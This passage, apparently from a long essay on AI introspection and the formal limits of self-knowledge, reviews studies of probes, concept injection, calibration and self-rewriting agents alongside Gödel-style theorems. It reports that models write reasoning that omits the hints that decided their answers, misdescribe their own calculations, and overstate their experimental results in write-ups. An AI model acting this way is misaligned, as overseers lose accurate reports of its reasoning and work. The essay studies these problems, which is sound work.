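Lindsey counted only trials in which the model named the right concept, but also kept injecting the vector while the model answered, so steering could explain the naming there too. It is still unclear whether Claude Opus 4.1 works like these open models. The comparison does suggest treating "I detect something" and "it is about dust" as separate reports, with better evidence for the first.

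### How much access the task requires

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tested how hard it is to find an injection. They gave a model nine short sentences, altered its activations during one of them, and asked the model to identify that sentence. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. On the same trials, they also looked for the altered sentence with a linear probe, a simple program that computes a weighted sum of activations. The model was OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have published versions from throughout its training.

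| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The information was therefore easy to find long before the model could report it. The same probe was right 37.2% of the time before any training, when the network's connections were still random, because an injection leaves a trace that spreads through the network as it processes the rest of the text.

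An observer who sees only the text would have to guess which sentence the researchers altered, because the text gives no clue. The model's 89.6% therefore counts as privileged access relative to that observer. But a probe that takes little compute does better than the model, so the model's result probably doesn't count under the definition that Song and colleagues proposed for the temperature case. The probe did learn from 288 labelled examples, while the model had none.

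Rubin and colleagues warn that a model that can locate a disturbance may still be unable to explain its reasoning or judge its own reliability. Accuracy also depended heavily on the set-up, falling from 89.6% to 37.7% when they altered a slightly later layer. The 89.6% was for a base model, one with no training as a chatbot, whereas Lindsey found that base models could not reliably detect injected concepts. But the tasks differed, since Rubin and colleagues always altered one sentence and asked only which it was.

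### Controlling internal states

A system might be able to change its own states as well as report them. Lindsey had models copy out a sentence while told either to "think about" an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not to. The activations for that word were stronger when the models were told to think about it. They were still above their normal level when the models were told not to, much as people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

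Li Ji-An and colleagues reported in 2025 that models could both predict and control measurements of their own activations. They sorted sentences into two groups by the activations each sentence produced, showed a model examples with the group labels, and asked it to label new sentences. But the labels followed the meaning of the sentences, such as whether they described something morally wrong. When Singh and colleagues removed this connection by using labels based on a random relabelling, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. A model could also control the measurement just by writing a kinder or crueller sentence.

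*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, September 2026) describes a stricter test. The researchers based it on experiments in which people watch a circle that grows or shrinks with some pattern in their brain activity, and learn to make it grow without being told what the pattern is. A language model had to output the same sentence 50 times and received a score after each attempt. The score came from a probe that measured a property of the model's activations, such as how positive they were. The researchers told the model to maximise the score but didn't explain what it measured. Since the sentence never changed, the model could succeed only by changing its internal state.

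The researchers tested four models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, using sentences about three subjects, and measured five layers in each. They compared sessions that rewarded a high reading with sessions that rewarded a low one. The difference was statistically significant in the right direction in 45 of 120 comparisons, but every effect was small. Of the significant results, 24 were among the 40 comparisons about sentiment and only 8 were among the 40 about truth.

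In the middle layer, the sentiment reading became more positive over the 50 attempts even in sessions that rewarded a less positive reading or gave random scores. Researchers who ran only sessions that rewarded a more positive reading might have mistaken this drift for control.

These models were much smaller than the leading ones, and failing at the task does not prove that a model lacks the ability. The aquarium experiment is still good evidence that instructions can change a model's internal states while its visible text stays the same. Aoki and colleagues did not find a model that can reliably discover by trial and error which of its hidden states to change.

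### Knowing what one does not know

An information-gathering system's most useful self-reports are about its own inquiry. A language model that can tell whether it knows an answer can decide whether to search for it, as the blocks robot had to do with the striped block. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested this ability by having models estimate, before answering a question, the probability that they would answer it correctly. Such estimates are calibrated if, for example, the model is right on 80% of the questions to which it gives a probability of 80%.

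A model can be well calibrated without privileged access to its own workings, because anyone can guess that it will know the capital of France and may not know the name of a village's third mayor. Binder and colleagues therefore propose two tests. First, a model's estimates should stay accurate on kinds of question that were not in its training, where it cannot rely on familiar signs of difficulty. Second, it should predict its own knowledge better than another model trained on the same record. They cite several studies with some evidence of the first, but only Kadavath and colleagues for the second. Those results, from models about as capable as GPT-3, were mixed but generally positive.

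A model might estimate its confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. If one answer is far more probable than the rest, the model can report high confidence. But these probabilities measure how strongly the model favours an answer, which may still be false. According to a survey by Aoki and colleagues, calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, often depends on how the question is worded or on special training.

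Singh and colleagues mention a similar weakness in people, who may judge that they will remember something because it seems familiar, without checking whether they remember it. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found a comparable mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model declined to answer questions about a person, but a familiar name suppressed this refusal. If the name was familiar but the model had little other information about the person, it could make up an answer.

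### Explaining how an answer came about

The reasoning that language models write out before they answer can be an incomplete record of their inquiry. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this in 2023 by giving models example multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern.

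In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had probably influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it 39% of the time.

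A written explanation can therefore be coherent and still leave out what decided the answer. If a hint in the prompt decided it, an outside observer can discover this by removing the hint and asking again, without access to the network. Binder and colleagues found that Llama 70B had no special advantage in predicting whether a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change its own answer. After training on this task, it was right 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5% of the time.

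Models can also give a wrong account of a calculation they have done correctly. Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features roughly estimated the sum, while another worked out that the last digit was 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding the digits in columns and carrying the one. It had learned that explanation from people but had developed its own method during training, and nothing had forced the two to match.

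### Reporting what an experiment found

A research project leaves code, measurements and logs outside the model, so a model does not need introspection to describe the project accurately. The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could carry out such a project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the task, which was to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had not seen. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

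The models ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated their results. Owen and Bye's summary is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise." Two newer models did better, though they already had information about the human method.

This evidence comes from one task, so we can't infer from it how often models exaggerate. We also can't tell whether the models misjudged their results or just described them in the confident style of published papers. The difference matters when a system works alone, because a model that relies on its own inflated conclusion may stop before it has answered the question, while one that only writes too confidently may continue its research. In either case, anyone who wants to know what the experiment found should read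 the measurements as well as the write-up.

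## Which of these limits apply to artificial systems

A proven limit applies to a system only if the system meets the proof's assumptions. Trained networks and software agents (programs that use a language model to choose actions, such as running code) meet only some of these assumptions. When a model exaggerates its results or misdescribes how it added two numbers, it is making an ordinary mistake that no theorem shows to be unavoidable.

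| Result | What it assumes | Does a network or software agent meet this? | What it then rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montague's theorem | The system can generalise about its knowledge, knows only truths, knows this, and knows what follows from its knowledge | A network doesn't. An agent with a formal knowledge base would if its designer chose these rules | Meeting all the assumptions without contradiction |
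| Löb's theorem | Conclusions are proofs from fixed, consistent axioms that include arithmetic | A network alone doesn't. An agent that acts only on proofs does | Proving in general that whatever it proves is true |
| Halting problem, Rice's theorem | One method has to work for every program, with no limit on time or memory | Only a tool meant to judge all possible programs | A test that is always right about behaviour, but not a proof about one program |
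| Wolpert's theorem | The system must be right in every possible case | Yes, if we want a guarantee | A guaranteed answer to "Is the answer you are now giving 'no'?" |
| Breuer's theorem | The observer records what it finds in its own state and is only part of what it measures | Yes | Telling apart all present states of itself and its surroundings |
| Moore's theorem, extended by Fields and colleagues | The system learns about itself only from the results of tests | A network without access to its files does. An agent that can read its code doesn't | Certainty that no fault will appear in a later test |

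Montague's and Löb's theorems are about systems whose conclusions fit together logically, and a language model's often don't. Its answer to a question may change when the question is reworded, and it fails to draw many consequences of its own statements. A contradiction in one of its answers therefore doesn't commit it to every other claim. The theorems don't apply to such a model because it is unreliable, so this isn't much of an advantage.

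Gödel's first theorem is harder to avoid. Suppose an agent never printed a false sentence of arithmetic. Another program could list every sentence the agent could print, by running it on every possible prompt with every possible series of random numbers. But no program can list all the truths of arithmetic without including a falsehood, so there are some truths the agent could never print.

Löb's theorem applies again if an engineer adds a proof checker. An agent might use a language model to suggest proofs, check them with a program such as Lean, and act only on those that pass. All the conclusions it accepts then follow from fixed axioms, so it cannot prove in general that whatever Lean accepts is true. The language model can still print "Lean is reliable", but this would be an opinion based on experience, much like a mathematician's.

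### The finiteness objection

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle it is possible to determine whether they will halt. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. If it is deterministic and receives no further input, after 2ⁿ steps it has either stopped or returned to an earlier state and will loop forever. An observer can find out which by simulating the machine for 2ⁿ steps.

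The observer needs about n bits for the simulated machine and another n for the counter, so a computer with a little over twice the machine's memory is enough. Time is the greater difficulty, because the observer may have to simulate as many steps as the machine has possible states. A machine with only 300 bits has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms, and a phone has many billions of bits.

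The machine cannot use this method on itself, because it has no room for both a copy of its whole memory and a counter. It also cannot predict itself faster than it runs, at least not by a method that works for every program. Suppose a program called forecast finishes within 900,000 steps and always predicts correctly which digit, 0 or 1, another program will print within a million steps. A programmer can write a program that obtains its own text by Kleene's method, runs forecast on it, and prints the other digit. If everything besides running forecast takes fewer than 100,000 steps, the program finishes within a million, and forecast is wrong about it.

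A slower forecaster could be right about this program by running it. Many programs also have shortcuts. If a program adds the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time, we can predict its answer with one multiplication and one division. The argument rules out only a shortcut that works for all programs.

An engineer can usually tell that a language model will stop, because each pass through the network takes a fixed amount of computation and whoever runs the model normally sets a maximum length for its answer. But the engineer may have no quicker way to find out what the model will print than to run it.

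Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that an agent also can't calculate how far ahead it can predict. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If the initial error is ε, the largest acceptable error is δ, and λ measures how fast errors grow, a forecast is useful for at most:

T = (1/λ) × log(δ/Cε)

Suppose that the constant C is 1, errors double every day, and we can accept an error 1,000 times the initial one. The forecast is then useful for about ten days, and measurements 1,000 times as precise would add only about ten more.

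Ganguly claims that no consistent reasoner can compute its own limit for arbitrary chaotic environments, but gives only a sketch of a proof. In one step, Ganguly argues that because a system can't prove its own consistency, it can't always verify its forecasts, but this doesn't follow. Even if the claim is true, it only rules out a method that works for every chaotic environment. An agent can still estimate its limit in the environment it is in by comparing its old forecasts with what happened.

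### An agent that can read its own files

An agent might be able to read its logs, its code and the weights of its language model (the numbers that training adjusts), and to start copies of itself.

The agent can use its logs to answer questions about its earlier conclusions, if the logging program recorded them. The logs don't yet contain the entry the agent is writing. The code completely describes the rest of the agent's program, and the description is accurate if these are the files that are running.

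Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, has far more weights than it can read at once. Its 405 billion weights take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and its context window holds about 128,000 tokens. Even if each token could hold a whole weight, the weights would fill the context window more than three million times.

An agent doesn't have to read all its weights at once. Kleene's theorem requires only that a program's text be available to it as data. The agent could run a short program that copies the file of weights, finds the largest one or changes a single number. It would then have what Case calls perfect low-level self-knowledge, but it might still not know what any of the weights do. The researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers had access to all its weights and still needed special methods to find out how it does this.

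An agent can find out what it would answer by asking a copy of itself, because a copy that receives the same input and the same random numbers should give the same answer, apart from small rounding differences that sometimes change the result. But once the agent has read that the copy answered "yes", its input has changed, and it may now answer "no". To imitate this new situation, the copy would have to consult a copy of its own, and so on. If the agent can run only ten copies, the tenth has to answer without consulting another. The copy's answer, like a public forecast, is a correct prediction only if reading it doesn't change the outcome.

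The agent can also use copies to measure its reliability. If they fail 30 out of 1,000 randomly chosen tasks, the agent can expect to fail about 3% of similar tasks, give or take a percentage point. It cannot test every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ inputs that are exactly 100 tokens long. A large enough machine could in principle try them all, but nobody could build it. Moore's theorem isn't the obstacle here, since the agent can examine its internal workings. Engineers can sometimes prove that a network behaves correctly on a whole range of inputs, but mostly for small networks and simple properties.

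### Does lasting self-improvement need complete self-access?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that a system can keep improving without human help only if it can obtain and use a complete description of itself. They think current language models fall short of this. They model their argument on von Neumann's idea of a critical size for machines. A machine below that size can build only machines simpler than itself, while a machine above it can build machines that are as complicated as itself or more so.

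They describe a program that turns its own text, e, into a new text, e′:

e′ = M(V(f(e)))

The function f simulates the program for a limited number of steps, V evaluates the simulation, and M changes the program's text in response. By Kleene's theorem, a program can do this with its own text. Without the step limit, the simulation might never finish. The new program can then do the same to itself, which produces a series of programs.

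Zhang and colleagues present three main theorems about such programs. According to their completeness theorem, the program can reach any text through a series of changes. But in the proof, they replace the program's rule for changing itself with one that works through possible texts in order, and they use an evaluation that accepts everything, so the result has little to do with improvement. The theorem also holds only if somebody can choose the rule. It is false as stated, because a program whose rule is to leave its text alone will never reach another text.

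Their necessity theorem seems right. It is about a finite system that can make any change to itself and receives no part of its text from outside. Such a system could choose to change nothing and output its whole text. It can't contain a literal copy of that text as one of its parts, so it must construct the text from a stored description, as von Neumann's machine does.

The last theorem applies Rice's theorem to new versions of a program. No method can decide, for every possible version, whether it performs well enough. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by evaluating a limited run, so they have no guarantee about what happens later.

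None of this proves that lasting improvement requires complete self-access. The necessity theorem assumes a system that can change every part of itself, but a system might improve for a very long time while one part stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues present the general claim as the "Introspection Threshold Conjecture" and don't prove it.

Zhang and colleagues call their verdict on current models an "architectural assessment". They point out that there is no established evidence that deployed models can read and control their own weights, that a single pass through a network does a limited amount of computation, and that models may have learned their self-descriptions from human writing. These are reasonable points, but access to the weights depends on what engineers allow, not on what is computable. They also argue that a network can only describe itself approximately because its weights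 are numbers, not symbols. This seems wrong, because a computer stores each weight as a fixed series of bits, which a program can copy exactly.

They also recommend enforcing safety rules from outside a program, where it cannot change them, because a program that can rewrite all its text can rewrite any safety rule in it. The recommendation is sensible, but their proof relies on the completeness theorem and has the same gap. A program would keep both its safety rule and its rule for changing itself if the second rule never altered either one.

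### Agents that rewrite their own code

Several agents already rewrite parts of themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeatedly rewrites its own code, tests each new version on programming tasks, and keeps the improved versions in a branching archive. Live-SWE-agent starts from a minimal program and extends it while working on a task.

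Another survey, *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), lists their scores on SWE-bench Verified, an older test made of real problems from software projects.

| Agent | What it changes | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SICA | Its own code | 17.0% | 53.0% |
| Live-SWE-agent | Its tools, while it works | 70.6% | 75.4% |

The projects' scores show that an agent can improve a great deal without complete access to itself. These agents change the code around a language model but not the model itself, and people supply the tasks used to measure improvement. Because the projects had different set-ups, their scores don't show which method is best.

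It is less clear how long such improvement can continue. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which models that criticised and revised their own answers stopped improving after a few rounds, and often got worse without outside feedback. An agent with a good outside test avoids part of this problem, but it may improve only at what the test measures.

Other methods change the weights. One, called SSR, trains a model by self-play and raised its score on the same test by 10.4 percentage points. The training program calculates how to adjust each weight, so the model never has to read or describe any of them. This is evidence that a system can improve a part of itself without representing that part.

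Zhang and colleagues could reply that the training program is outside the model, so the model isn't improving itself. But if we count the model, the training program and the disk that holds the weights as one system, that system does change its own weights. Whether a system improves itself therefore depends on what we count as part of it, as with the robot and its writing board.

### Do people escape these limits?

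Lucas's 1961 argument that the mind is not a machine relies on Gödel's first theorem. Suppose somebody claims that a particular machine can prove everything a human mathematician can. Gödel's method produces a sentence G equivalent to "This machine does not prove G." If the machine is consistent, it can't prove G, but we can see that G is true. Lucas concluded that the mind can always do something the machine can't. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, defended similar arguments in books from 1989 and 1994, and proposed that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate.

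Hilary Putnam had already given the standard reply in 1960. We can see that G is true only if we know that the machine is consistent. Without that knowledge, we can prove only "If this machine is consistent, then G", and the machine can prove this too. Nobody knows how to check the consistency of a machine complicated enough to imitate a mathematician.

People's reasoning may not be consistent either. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, published a set of axioms in 1893 that he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction.

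C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas is consistent, the sentence is true, and everyone except him can consistently assert it. This doesn't show that other people's minds are more powerful than his, just as a machine's inability to prove its own Gödel sentence doesn't show that our minds are more powerful than the machine.

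Penrose's 1994 argument begins by supposing that I know which program I am and know that its conclusions are always true. This leads to a contradiction, and Penrose concludes that I am not a program. But Reinhardt's theorem shows that a machine that is a program can't know both things either. I might therefore be a program without knowing which one, or without knowing that I am always right. Both gaps in my knowledge seem very likely if I am a program. This reply shows that Gödel's theorem doesn't settle whether people are machines, though it doesn't prove that they are.

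Fraser, Solé and De las Cuevas (2021), in *Why Can the Brain (and Not a Computer) Make Sense of the Liar Paradox?*, claim a different advantage for people. They say that a computer given the liar sentence gets caught in an endless loop, whereas a person notices the contradiction and moves on. In their model of the brain, one part holds the current thought and another draws conclusions from it, and each affects the other. In one example, a reasoner derives a claim at step 9 and its opposite at step 10, then remembers both at step 11, without the brain ever being in two incompatible states at once.

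A computer can do this too. Fraser and colleagues accept that any "inference-making device" can represent a contradiction in this way if it has a register that records the stage its reasoning has reached. A program can set v to 1, calculate 1 − v, find that the two differ, do the same for 0, and print "no consistent value". It would loop only if its programmer made it keep swapping the values without a stopping rule.

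They also say that computers lack the feedback found in brains, but a computer constantly reads what it has just written to its own memory. Their model may describe the brain well, but it also fits a program that stores dated beliefs, as active logic does.

### Can a formal system state its own limits?

Buono (2026) argues in *A Non-Formulable Theorem* that no finite system of rules can originate the theorem that states its own limits, although it could understand the theorem if somebody supplied it. Buono applies this to any consistent system that can represent enough arithmetic, including AI systems.

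For decades, logicians have used formal systems to prove theorems about the limits of formal systems. Natarajan Shankar began checking Gödel's first incompleteness theorem by machine in 1986. *A Machine-Assisted Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (Paulson, 2014) describes the first machine-checked proof of the second theorem. Paulson followed a published proof that had a significant gap, which he closed by a different method. The proofs of both theorems took fewer than 12,400 lines, according to *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021).

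Paulson used a theory of finite sets. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, describe proofs of both theorems for arithmetic itself, which they completed in Lean in 2024. They also checked a stronger form of Löb's theorem, which a weak system of arithmetic can prove about its own proofs. With □ for "I can prove", it is:

□(□p → p) → □p

This gives a direct test of Buono's claim.

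1. Let p be "0 = 1". As in the proof of Gödel's second theorem, □p → p then means "I am consistent."
2. The theorem then becomes "If I can prove that I am consistent, I can prove that 0 = 1."
3. Turned round, this is "If I am consistent, I cannot prove that I am consistent."

The system therefore proves a theorem about its own limits, on the condition that it is consistent. It cannot prove the theorem without that condition, because it would then have proved its own consistency. Buono is right that a consistent system leaves some truths about itself unproved, as Gödel showed, but the system can still state the limit conditionally.

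Buono defines "autonomously generates" to mean that a proof exists using the system's rules, so it doesn't matter if people found these proofs and a machine only checked them. A program that listed every consequence of the axioms would eventually print the sentence in step 3, even if nobody had programmed anything about Gödel into it.

Buono's argument has gaps that lead to the wrong conclusion. Buono claims that a finite system cannot represent itself because the representation would have to contain another, and so on without end. Von Neumann's tape and Kleene's theorem show how to avoid this regress. Buono also claims that a program can decide whether a sentence has a proof by listing all the proofs, but if there is no proof, the search may never end.

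Originating such a theorem, in the ordinary sense, means discovering it unprompted, and these proofs don't show whether a machine could do that. Saitou and Noguchi wrote their main proofs without AI. They later used Claude for other proofs, after choosing the strategy and writing the statements themselves. In a separate experiment, a language model wrote a Lean proof that ordinary arithmetic cannot prove a truth about Goodstein sequences, number sequences that can grow enormously but always end at zero. Logicians had known this since 1982, and people gave the model the task, so the model did not discover the limit. But Buono's argument gives no reason to think that a machine couldn't have discovered it.
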